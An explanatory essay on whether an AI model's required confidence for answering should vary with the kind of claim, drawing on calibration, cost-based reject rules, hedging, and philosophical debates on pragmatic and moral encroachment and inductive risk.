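# Should an AI's required confidence depend on the kind of claim it makes?

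## What does it mean to require a level of confidence before making a claim?

A required level of confidence, or threshold, is the lowest probability of being right at which a speaker may make a claim. Institutions that act on uncertain claims often set a threshold in advance. Criminal courts require more proof than civil courts, and particle physicists require stronger results than most psychologists do before they announce a finding. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude raise the same problem on a far larger scale. They run on large language models, which companies train on enormous amounts of text and which are right about some things and wrong about others. Researchers can usually use the model to estimate roughly how likely a given answer is to be correct. Someone then has to decide how high that probability must be before the assistant gives the answer, and whether the same threshold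 should apply to every kind of claim.

Suppose an assistant is 85% sure of three things: a film came out in 1994, a user's tax return is due on 31 January, and the right dose of a syrup for a two-year-old is 5 millilitres. Hardly anyone would object if it simply answered "1994". The tax date is worth giving too, though most people would want a reminder to check it. For the dose, a parent would probably be better off hearing "I don't know, ask a pharmacist" than a figure with about a one in seven chance of being wrong. The assistant is equally sure of all three claims, so something other than its confidence must justify treating them differently.

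### Evidence, confidence, threshold and wording

Ordinary talk of being "sure enough" doesn't distinguish between evidence, confidence, threshold and wording. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as the text a model learned from or a page it has just looked up. Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a speaker or model gives to the claim being true. The threshold, written t, is the lowest confidence at which the speaker may make the claim. The wording can be flat, with no sign of doubt ("The film came out in 1994"), or hedged, with some sign of it ("I think it came out in 1994"). A speaker can also abstain, which means declining to answer.

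Someone can have strong evidence without being confident of an outcome. A person who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and found it fair has excellent evidence, but still gives heads only a 50% chance on the next toss. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), written for the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses separate scales for evidence and probability. The first, from "very low" to "very high", rates the evidence and how far experts agree about it; the second gives probabilities. Confusingly, the IPCC calls the first scale "confidence", and the note warns authors not to read it as a probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued for all US intelligence agencies, similarly separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence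 in the basis for that judgement. It forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, combining them had confused senior readers.

The distinction affects what an assistant should do next. If the 85% rests on a few stray web pages, one search might raise it to 99% or lower it to 5%, but another search is mostly a waste of time if the figure already rests on everything anyone has published.

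A model's confidence and the threshold it must reach before answering can be distinguished in practice as well as by definition. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and recorded its confidence in each choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to give no answer, and a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its earlier confidence had been about 77%, although nobody had given it that threshold. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual, with ten points more confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. In a second model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, the team altered the internal activity associated with high or low confidence, and abstention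 ranged from 7% to 66.5%. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in the model's confidence and about a quarter from changes in the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

The stakes of a claim should affect how much confidence is required to make it and how it is worded, but not the confidence itself. The risk that a wrong dose could hurt a child is a good reason to require more than 85% confidence or to add a warning, but it doesn't make 5 millilitres any more or less likely to be correct. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose them anything from 0.1 to 100. The models' reported confidence stayed nearly flat across the whole range, as it should, but so did their willingness to answer, which should have fallen as the penalty rose.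 High stakes can still change confidence indirectly, by prompting someone to look up the dose and so find new evidence.

Some philosophers think that knowledge itself takes stronger evidence when more is at risk, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, describes a host who has made two near-identical sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one with a nut-free spread, and who remembers that the nut-free one is on the right. Then a guest turns out to have a severe peanut allergy. On this view, the host may no longer know which sandwich is safe. Evidentialists reply that the host knows it as well as before, because the evidence is the same and only the right way to act has changed.

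Both sides in that dispute can hold the probability fixed while the threshold for belief moves. In *Great Expectations*, Ganson imagines two people with the same evidence and the same justified confidence. That confidence meets the threshold for outright belief for one of them, but not for the other, who is in greater peril. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, use the name pragmatic credal reductivism for the general view that believing something just is having confidence above a threshold that varies with practical factors. Ganson thinks the simple version of this view fails, but keeps the threshold as one part of a fuller account. Even Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, accept that practical factors can shift a threshold for belief. An assistant's developer can use a threshold that varies in this way without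 deciding what knowledge is.

### What a hedge does

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, compare "Jane left the party" with "Jane left the party, I think". Both put forward the same proposition, but the speaker takes less responsibility for it in the second. Benton and van Elswyk sort hedges into two groups. Some report a weak attitude ("I suspect", "if I'm not mistaken"), and others point to a source or kind of evidence that people tend to regard as unreliable ("reportedly", "perhaps"). A speaker can normally hedge a claim and also admit to not knowing it, as in "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did". Without "I believe", the sentence sounds close to a contradiction. They take this as a sign that an unhedged claim presents the speaker as knowing.

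"Probably" can hedge a claim or be part of it. "Jane probably left" is a hedged claim about Jane when it answers "Who left the party?", but a flat claim about a probability when it answers "Who probably left?" An assistant that says "There is an 85% chance that the film came out in 1994" is therefore making a flat claim about a probability, and it can be wrong about the 85%.

Words like "likely" also have no fixed numerical meaning. On the IPCC's scale, 85% is "likely", which covers everything from 66% up, and "very likely" begins at 90%. On ODNI's scale, 85% is already "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret such words differently depending on how serious the consequences seem, so "likely" may suggest a different probability in a claim about a dose than in one about a film. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found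 that, without special prompting or training, most models' hedges match their accuracy poorly.

A speaker who can hedge needs at least two confidence thresholds, a high one for flat claims and a lower one for hedged claims, and should abstain below both. A developer might set them at 0.8 and 0.5 for a film's release year, and at 0.99 and 0.95 for a child's dose of medicine. An assistant that is 85% confident in each answer would then state the year flatly and decline to give the dose. It could instead give the dose with a hedge. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue for hedging in general, because a suitably hedged error is a hypothesis for the user to consider, and the assistant need not suppress the many uncertain answers that are right. Their argument seems correct for most questions, but it is weaker when the user will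 act immediately on whatever number the assistant gives, even if it is hedged.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a speaker's confidence matches how often they are right. A speaker is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims they hold with 80% confidence turn out to be true, and likewise at every other confidence level. The hypothetical model below is perfectly calibrated over 1,000 questions.

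| Confidence | Answers | True | False | Wrong answers given if this is the lowest level allowed | True answers held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 | 20 | 410 |
| 85% | 200 | 170 | 30 | 50 | 240 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 | 110 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 | 210 | 0 |

This model is perfectly calibrated, but someone still has to choose how confident it must be before it answers. If it answers everything, users get 790 right answers and 210 wrong ones. If it answers only when it is 95% confident, they get 20 wrong answers but lose 410 right ones. Answering everything may be sensible for film trivia, but for drug doses, even the 95% threshold leaves one answer in twenty wrong. The choice depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a missing one, which calibration can't determine.

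A developer should not build caution into the confidence itself, because doing so ruins calibration. Suppose the developer, worried about overdoses, trains the model to report 60% on dose questions where it would otherwise have reported 85%. About 85% of those answers will still be right, so the reported figure is now false, and a pharmacist who relies on it will discount good information. Raising the threshold t to 0.95 on dose questions would hold back the same answers and keep the reported confidence accurate. Gao's *Credal Pragmatism* offers a rival to the moving-threshold account, in which practical pressures act directly on a person's confidence. That could well be right about nervous humans, but it would be a poor design for an assistant.

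A threshold's usefulness also depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In an extreme case described by Yona and colleagues, a model that puts 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none. In their more realistic simulation, a well-calibrated model started with 25% of its answers wrong, and cutting that to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right ones. Researchers score discrimination by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Coin-flipping scores 0.5, the simulated model scored 0.71, and published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. At 0.85, the same cut in errors would still discard about 28% of the right answers.

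A developer can state the threshold in the prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is greater than t, with a penalty for mistakes that makes this the best policy. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a prompt of the same form, with two worked examples. The model should answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and "IDK" when asked what number an unspecified person privately chose yesterday.

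Following such an instruction takes more than a willingness to abstain. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) lists three requirements: abstention must be an available reply, the model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with t. If the model's beliefs do not depend on the threshold, raising t can only remove answers. In the table, raising t from 0.8 to 0.9 removes the answer in the 85% row and changes nothing else. This provides a simple check, because a model that declines a question at 0.8 and answers it at 0.9 is not applying a threshold.

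### Unlikely claims and costly errors

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Weinberg (2024) observes in *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?* that the maxim's truth depends on what "extraordinary" means. An extraordinary claim may be improbable or it may be very important, and these two kinds of claim need to be treated differently.

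An improbable claim has a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before the new evidence comes in. To update on that evidence, we multiply the prior odds by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a film website's reports are 19 times likelier to appear when they are true. If it reports that a film came out in 1994, when 1994 and 1995 had seemed equally probable, the odds go from 1:1 to 19:1, a confidence of 95%. If it reports that the director shot the whole film in one day, which had a prior of 1%, the odds go from 1:99 to 19:99, a confidence of only about 16%. Reaching 95% for the one-day story would take evidence about 1,900 times likelier if the story is true than if it is false. Science-Based Medicine's *Prior Probability* applies the same reasoning to medical treatments, arguing that an implausible one needs a great deal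 of credible confirming data and that, as the prior approaches zero, no quantity of error-prone trial results should be enough.

In that example, both claims had to reach the same 95% threshold, but the unlikely one needed stronger evidence to get there. When an error would be more serious, the threshold itself rises. If someone stands to lose money by getting the film's year wrong, and so wants 99% confidence, the starting odds are still even, but the evidence must now be 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, up from 19 times. A claim can be improbable but harmless if wrong, like the one-day story, or very probably right but dangerous if wrong, like a standard dose from a standard reference book.

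A well-formed confidence of 85% already takes into account how probable the claim was before the evidence, so a developer who demands 95% because the claim is surprising counts the surprise twice. The extra margin makes sense only if the developer has reason to think the model neglects priors, and even then it is better to correct the confidence.

### Sorting claims into types

A rule that sets different confidence thresholds for different claims needs a way to group the claims. The most obvious way is by subject, with one threshold for medicine and another for cinema. This is easy to apply but rather coarse, because a claim about the year a chemist discovered a drug would have the same threshold as a claim about its dose.

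Claims can be grouped by how well anyone could establish them from the available evidence. A tax deadline is listed on an official page, but a dead general's private motives may be impossible to recover. The guidance from Mastrandrea and colleagues takes this approach, with six grades. The lowest is for quantities so ambiguous or poorly understood that authors should describe only the evidence and the agreement among experts, and the highest is for quantities for which they can give a full probability distribution.

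Claims also differ in what the speaker does by making them. "The club's money is missing" is a report, while "The treasurer took the club's money" is an accusation. Finally, a rule can set the required confidence by the consequences of error, which differed between the dose and the film. Those consequences depend partly on the listener, because a novelist who wants a plausible dose for a scene runs none of the parent's risk.

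One sentence can fall under all of these headings. "Dr Marsh gave the patient ten times the normal dose" is a medical claim that accuses a named person. A hospital chart could settle it, though the assistant has probably not seen the chart. A false accusation may wreck the doctor's career, but if the claim is true and the assistant keeps quiet, other patients may be in danger. Standards for medical facts and for accusations could easily require different levels of confidence, and people with an interest in the outcome will disagree about which standard applies.

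Four main positions are open to anyone who sets the rules for an assistant:

- Every flat claim should meet the same threshold, whatever it is about; the nearest view in philosophy is the knowledge norm, which Benton and van Elswyk favour and which tells speakers to assert only what they know.
- Each type of claim should have its own threshold, which somebody fixes and publishes in advance.
- The assistant should judge each case separately, by what an error would cost this user in this situation.
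- The assistant should apply no threshold at all, but state its probability and leave the user to decide whether it is high enough.

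## Why should the required confidence differ from one claim to another?

The usual argument for varying the required confidence is that some mistakes do more harm than others. A short calculation turns that harm into a threshold. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining scores 0. An assistant with confidence p will be right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when p is greater than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(1 + L). The right-hand side is the threshold:

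t = L/(1 + L)

If a mistake is as bad as a right answer is good, L is 1 and the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 90% when L is 9, to 95% when L is 19 and to 99% when L is 99. Equivalently, the odds of being right must be better than L to 1. Confidence of 85% means odds of about 5.7 to 1, so an assistant that is 85% sure of a film's release year should give it if a wrong year is five times as bad as a right one is good, but not if it is six times as bad.

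L is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how much is at stake. If a right answer would save a life and a wrong one would cost a life, the stakes are high, but L is 1, so 51% confidence is enough. L can be very large even for an idle question. Someone who wonders whether a neighbour has a criminal record gains almost nothing from a correct answer, but the neighbour could lose a great deal from a false one.

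The rule comes from research on pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best policy for a system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Researchers now usually write Chow's rule with a penalty of 0 for a right classification, 1 for a wrong one and c for a rejection. The system should then classify only when its confidence is above 1 − c, which is the same threshold as before if c equals 1/(1 + L). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, which corresponds to L = 4. Any confidence above 0.8 is then enough to classify, so the system doesn't have to work out whether the exact figure is 0.88 or 0.96. Legal theorists have used much the same arithmetic to derive standards of proof.

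Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the rule to language models. They show that an error penalty of L leads to the same decisions as a reward of t for abstaining, so a test that takes off 3 points for a wrong answer is equivalent to one that gives 75% credit for "I don't know". Choosing L is the hard part. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers, so any L above zero would fit it. Some tests deduct 1 point for every error, which sets the threshold at 50% for both the acronym and the lift.

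### Adding hedged claims

Kalai and colleagues leave hedged answers out of their scheme, but these are easy to add. Suppose a hedged right answer is worth 0.7, because the user trusts it less or takes time to check it, and a hedged wrong answer loses only 0.3L, because many users will check before they act. At 85% confidence, a flat claim is then worth 0.85 − 0.15L. A hedged claim is worth 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3L × 0.15, or 0.595 − 0.045L.

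| L | Flat claim at 85% | Hedged claim at 85% | Abstention | Best choice at 85% | Hedge above | State flatly above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0 | Flat claim | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 9 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0 | Hedged claim | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| 19 | −2.00 | −0.26 | 0 | Abstention | 89.1% | 97.8% |

The cut-offs in the last two columns come from comparing two options at a time. Hedging beats abstaining when 0.7p is greater than 0.3L(1 − p), which means p > 3L/(7 + 3L). Dropping the hedge gains another 0.3 if the claim is true and loses another 0.7L if it is false, so a flat claim beats a hedged one when p > 7L/(3 + 7L). An assistant that is 85% sure should make a flat claim when L is below about 2.4, hedge when L is between 2.4 and about 13.2, and abstain above that.

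The 0.7 and the 0.3 are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Hedging is worthwhile here because it removes 70% of the harm of an error but only 30% of the benefit of a right answer. If it reduced both by the same proportion, it would never be the best choice. If a parent would measure out 5 millilitres of syrup however doubtful the assistant sounded, a hedged error might do 0.9L of harm. With L at 9, the hedged claim would then score −0.62, which is worse than the flat claim, and the assistant should abstain. Hedges could also fail to prevent much harm if an assistant hedged everything, because users would probably stop noticing them.

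The example also assumes that the 85% is well calibrated and that every wrong answer is equally bad. Neither assumption is safe for a dose, where a 10% error may be harmless but a tenfold error may be fatal.

### The cost of silence

All these calculations scored abstaining as 0, but in an emergency an unanswered question leaves the user worse off. If abstaining scores −S instead, answering flatly beats it when p − (1 − p)L is greater than −S, and the threshold falls to (L − S)/(1 + L).

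Suppose a child is having a severe allergic reaction several hours from any hospital, and an adult asks how to use an adrenaline injector. Wrong instructions would be dangerous, so let L be 19. If there were no penalty for silence, the assistant would need 95% confidence to give the instructions flatly. If the penalty for silence, S, is 4, it needs only 75%. At 85% confidence, a flat answer scores −2.00, a hedged one −0.26 and silence −4.00, so the assistant should give the instructions with a hedge. Once S is as large as L, an answer at any confidence is better than none. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) similarly says that if the penalty for declining to predict is too high, a classifier does better by always making a prediction.

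An assistant can often lower S without answering, by telling the user to call an ambulance or ask a pharmacist. This works only if the user can reach that help. For the same medicine and the same confidence, "ask a pharmacist" may be the right response to a dose question at noon in a city, while a hedged answer may be better at night on a remote farm.

### Do higher stakes change what a speaker knows?

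If pragmatic encroachment is right, the confidence that the knowledge norm requires for a claim depends on the stakes. The best-known argument for encroachment rests on a pair of stories that Keith DeRose devised in 1992 and Stanley adapted in *Knowledge And Practical Interests*. Hannah and Sarah are driving home on a Friday with their paychecks, and the queues at the bank are long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. In one story, they have no bills due, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. In the other, they have a bill to pay and almost nothing in the account. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah says she doesn't know whether it will be open.

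Many readers think Hannah is right both times, although her memory of that Saturday is the same in both cases. DeRose took this to show that the word "know" has a stricter meaning in some conversations than in others. Stanley concluded that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for them.

Fantl and McGrath (2019), in *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, reach a similar conclusion from the principle that people can rely on what they know. Unless knowledge requires certainty, a person can know something despite a small chance of error. The stakes can affect whether that chance is small enough for the person to rely on the claim, and so whether the person knows it. Fantl and McGrath say they would gladly give up this conclusion if anyone could defend the view that knowledge requires certainty. They also reject the slogan that higher stakes always make knowing harder.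 They claim only that, in some pairs of cases, a person knows something in one case but not in the other because the stakes differ.

One consequence is that a person can gain knowledge without learning anything about the matter. Suppose a traveller has an important interview in Foxboro and doesn't know whether a train stops there. If the interview is cancelled, the traveller may now know that it does. Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne add a case in which a railway attendant announces a $500 charge for answering the question. Checking costs so much that the traveller should simply board, but it seems bizarre that the traveller could gain knowledge because of the charge. Fantl and McGrath reply that the traveller still can't properly rely on the train's route in that case, but they accept that the traveller can gain knowledge when the interview is cancelled. These examples are puzzling only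 as claims about knowledge. It isn't odd that a traveller should act on weaker evidence when a mistake matters less or when checking is expensive, and the formula with S in it allows for both.

*Knowledge* (Weatherson 2024) defends a version of the view in which the limit comes from long odds rather than high stakes. A person can know what they had for breakfast and still sensibly refuse to bet on it at a billion to one. A person can also lose knowledge when little is at stake, if checking would be trivially easy. Of the views that tie knowledge to practical interests, this one is closest to the formula, because L also measures odds.

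People who think knowledge doesn't depend on stakes explain the bank stories in several ways. Nagel (2008), in *Knowledge ascriptions and the psychological consequences of changing stakes*, draws on experiments in which people with more at stake searched for more information and took longer to settle on a belief. The Hannah who has a bill to pay may not have made up her mind, and a person with no settled belief doesn't know. If we are told that she is just as confident as she is when little is at stake, Nagel thinks readers will assume she has rushed to a conclusion, and haste makes people less accurate.

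In *A Remark on the Bank Cases*, Barz (2021) argues that readers understand "The bank will be open tomorrow" differently in the two stories. When little depends on whether the bank is open, they take Hannah to mean that it usually opens on Saturdays, which one remembered visit may be enough to establish. When a bill is due, they take her to mean that it will open this particular Saturday, which the same memory can't establish. This may not explain every case, but it is a useful warning for anyone designing an assistant. If a user with a mortgage payment due asks "Is the bank open on Saturdays?", they need to know whether it will be open tomorrow, which could be a public holiday. An assistant that is 97% sure of the usual hours may be much less sure that the bank will be open tomorrow.

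Whether stakes matter seems to depend on how researchers put the question. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* notes that studies have rarely found an effect of stakes when they hold a character's evidence fixed and ask whether the character knows, but have consistently found one when they ask how much evidence the character would need. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, Moruzzi, Romero and colleagues (2019) presented bank cases in 14 languages and concluded that stakes play no role in ordinary judgements about who knows what. Asking how much evidence somebody needs comes close to asking for a threshold, so the results fit the idea that stakes change people's thresholds but not how they use the word "know".

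The most useful reply for an assistant's designers comes from Brown (2008), *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*. Brown argues that the standard for relying on a claim varies with context, and that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet it. In one of Brown's examples, a woman checks a railway website and plans to catch the 12.20 express. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Most philosophers would say that she doesn't know about the train, because she is right by luck, but she is surely entitled to plan around it. In other cases, knowledge isn't enough. A mother can reasonably criticize her daughter for staying so late at a party without being certain of a bus home, even if the daughter knew there was one.

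### When someone else bears the cost

A wrong answer often hurts someone other than the person who asked the question. *Radical Moral Encroachment*, by Basu, describes an evening at a club with about 500 guests, 5 of them Black, and 50 staff, all of them Black. A member named Agnes sees a Black man in a tuxedo and concludes that he works there. Given these numbers, she has a 91% chance of being right, and most people would believe it will rain tomorrow on a 90% forecast. Yet Agnes has done something wrong. Basu argues that the threshold for justified belief rises with the moral stakes, so her evidence falls short. Philosophers call this moral encroachment.

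According to Basu, Sarah Moss and Renée Bolinger define the fault more narrowly. They hold that someone who uses statistics about a group to draw a conclusion about one member fails, both morally and as a thinker, by ignoring the possibility that this person is an exception. Basu objects that this doesn't explain why some statistical beliefs seem perfectly acceptable, and thinks the difference is the history of exclusion that makes the mistake an insult. Basu also credits Richard Rudner with making a similar argument about scientific hypotheses in 1953.

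Much of this fits the formula if L includes harm to third parties. Basu's view goes further, because it holds that Agnes would wrong the man even if he were on the staff. Including this in the formula requires a penalty, W, that applies whether the claim is right or wrong. The threshold for a flat claim then becomes (L + W)/(1 + L). If W equals 1, the value of a right answer, only certainty is enough, and if W is greater than 1, even certainty isn't. Quanbeck and Worsnip doubt that such a prohibition has anything to do with justification, because no amount of evidence could lift it. A developer who agrees with Basu about some class of claims should probably forbid them rather than set a threshold of 99.9%.

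Moral considerations can also lower the threshold. In Basu's example, a woman reports sexual harassment, and someone who withholds belief may wrong her. *Moral Encroachment Under Moral Uncertainty* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) discusses cases in which moral considerations conflict, so that their overall effect on a belief is unclear. The claim that Dr Marsh gave a patient ten times the normal dose is such a case. If L is 19 and silence does no harm, the assistant needs 95% confidence. If the harm of silence is 10 because other patients are at risk, 45% is enough. The assistant could therefore reasonably give a hospital's safety officer and a curious neighbour different replies to the same question.

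### Rules by type or judgement by case

The arithmetic doesn't require sorting claims into types. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost, c(x), that can be different for every input x. An assistant that could always estimate the costs correctly could calculate a new threshold for each question and wouldn't need types. The case for types depends on how badly the assistant would estimate the costs, and on the value of having rules in advance.

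The obvious objection to types is that the stakes vary within each one. Suppose 100 people ask about the dose of a medicine, and the assistant is 85% sure of its answer each time. Fifty are just curious, with L = 1, and fifty are about to give the medicine to someone, with L = 19. An assistant that can tell them apart should answer the first group without hedging and decline to answer the second. By the scores in the table, it would get 50 × 0.70, or 35 points. With one rule for all dose questions, the best it can do is hedge every time, which gets 50 × 0.55 − 50 × 0.26, or 14.5 points, less than half as many.

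But an assistant that judges each case will sometimes mistake an urgent question for an idle one. Each time it does so and answers flatly, it loses 2 points on average. If it made eleven such mistakes among the 50 urgent questions, it would score lower than the type rule. That error rate seems quite possible, because a short message asking for a dose contains few clues about why the user wants it. The assistant would then have to act on its estimate of L, but the models that Wang and colleagues tested barely changed how often they answered even when the prompt stated the penalty.

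Setting thresholds by type of claim can also compensate for bad confidence estimates. Chow's rule is optimal only if the system's probabilities are exactly right, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that this is impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a separate threshold for each class of data when the probabilities contain errors, and reports a better trade-off between errors and rejections on remote-sensing images. When an assistant is 85% confident, it might be right 85% of the time about geography but only 70% of the time about obscure case law. A developer who can't correct the confidence estimates can still set a higher threshold for case law.

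Rules by type of claim are also more predictable. A pharmacist who knows that an assistant states a dose without hedging only when it is more than 99% confident knows how far to trust an unhedged dose, and an outside auditor can check whether the company meets that threshold. Nobody can easily check an estimate of L that the assistant makes anew in each conversation.

Such estimates are also easy to bias. A company may want its assistant to seem helpful, an advertiser may want it to recommend a product, and each would benefit if the assistant judged errors to be minor. Defenders of encroachment have a related problem, because they want the risk of missing a vital train to affect what a person is justified in believing, but they don't want a bribe to affect it. Quanbeck and Worsnip report Worsnip's argument that none of the most promising principles separates the two. A developer can avoid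 the difficulty by deciding in advance which consequences of an error count for each type of claim, including harm to the user and to third parties but excluding lost advertising revenue.

An assistant also repeats its errors across a huge number of users. If a million people ask about the same tax deadline and the assistant is 85% sure of it, there may be a 15% chance that nearly all of them get the wrong date. This affects the threshold when the harm grows faster than the number of errors, but not when the harms just add up, because the benefits of a right answer are multiplied by the same million. The harm can grow faster because a person might normally discover a wrong date by asking a friend, but not if the friend has asked the same assistant. Someone who sets a threshold for all tax deadlines can take this into account, while someone judging from one conversation will probably miss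 it.

These arguments favour setting a default threshold by claim type and letting the facts of the case change it. The default for a medicine's dose could be high, with separate, lower thresholds for a novelist's scene and for an emergency in which the user can't reach help. A developer should write the emergency exception into the rule beforehand, because a blanket requirement of 99% could leave someone without an answer when even an uncertain one would be much better than none.

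## Could the AI state its probability and let the user set the standard?

An assistant that gave a probability with every answer could let the user set the threshold. Of the 100 people who ask about a dose, half are curious and half are about to give the medicine. An assistant that couldn't tell the two groups apart did best by hedging every time, which earned 14.5 points. If it instead told everyone "5 millilitres, 85% likely to be right", the curious could accept the answer, because they need only 50% confidence, and the others could ignore it, because they need 95%. That would earn 35 points, as many as if the assistant had guessed every user's purpose correctly. This depends on the 85% being accurate, and on users understanding it and knowing how bad a mistake would be.

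### Rudner and Jeffrey

In the 1950s, philosophers argued over a similar proposal for scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must make ethical judgements because their work includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how high a probability of avoiding an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before they exploded the first atomic bomb.

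Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is safe, either the doctor or the vet gets bad advice. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because the vet then goes without a vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey thought the scientist could either give both of them the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

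A scientist who publishes a paper can't ask every reader what the vaccine is for, so reporting a probability is usually the only practical choice. An assistant can often ask its user about the intended use. Jeffrey's example is therefore a good argument against using one threshold for all users, but it doesn't show that stating a probability is better than judging each case.

The user still has to turn the probability into a decision. In another of Jeffrey's examples, someone thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. That person could bet a small sum on the ice holding, but has to either skate or stay off it. If a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, 80% is more than enough. If it is five times as bad, the skater needs more than 83% and should stay on the bank. The formula is the same as before, but the skater supplies L.

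Jeffrey admitted that the proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, without a probability beside them. An assistant's answer about a medicine might contain thirty separate claims, and a probability after each would make it almost unreadable. If the assistant leaves out the probabilities for claims it is nearly sure of, someone has to set the threshold for "nearly sure".

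Rudner had also anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. It does seem possible to be 85% confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about one's confidence, but telling somebody "85%" can still do harm. If an assistant is right only 70% of the time when it reports 85%, a user who needs 80% will act on the claim when they shouldn't. The harm is more limited than with a flat claim, because the wrong figure misleads only users whose thresholds lie between 70% and 85%.

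### Judgements that come before the probability

The philosopher Carl Hempel called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists take such risks long before they have a result to report. Her main example is a cancer study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists classified the same slides of the female rats' livers for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists on the 1990 team resorted to voting, and treated four votes as a consensus.

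A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than one who calls them all cancerous. After the 1990 count, Maine relaxed its regulation. Researchers can often prevent such leanings from distorting a comparison by hiding which animals received which dose. Here, other damage revealed which livers came from animals given the two highest doses, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

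Any estimate of dioxin's risk based on these counts depends on the pathologists' decisions, and a regulator can't undo those decisions by choosing a different threshold at the end. Douglas concludes that scientists should weigh the foreseeable harm from errors throughout their work. She adds that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, so scientists can't leave all responsibility for the consequences to others.

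The meaning of an assistant's stated probability depends on what its developer counts as a correct answer. To check whether a model is right 85% of the time when it reports 85%, a developer needs a rule for marking its answers. The model might pass if the rule accepts any dose within 20% of the reference figure, but score only 70% if the rule requires the exact dose. A parent who reads "85%" can't tell which rule the developer used.

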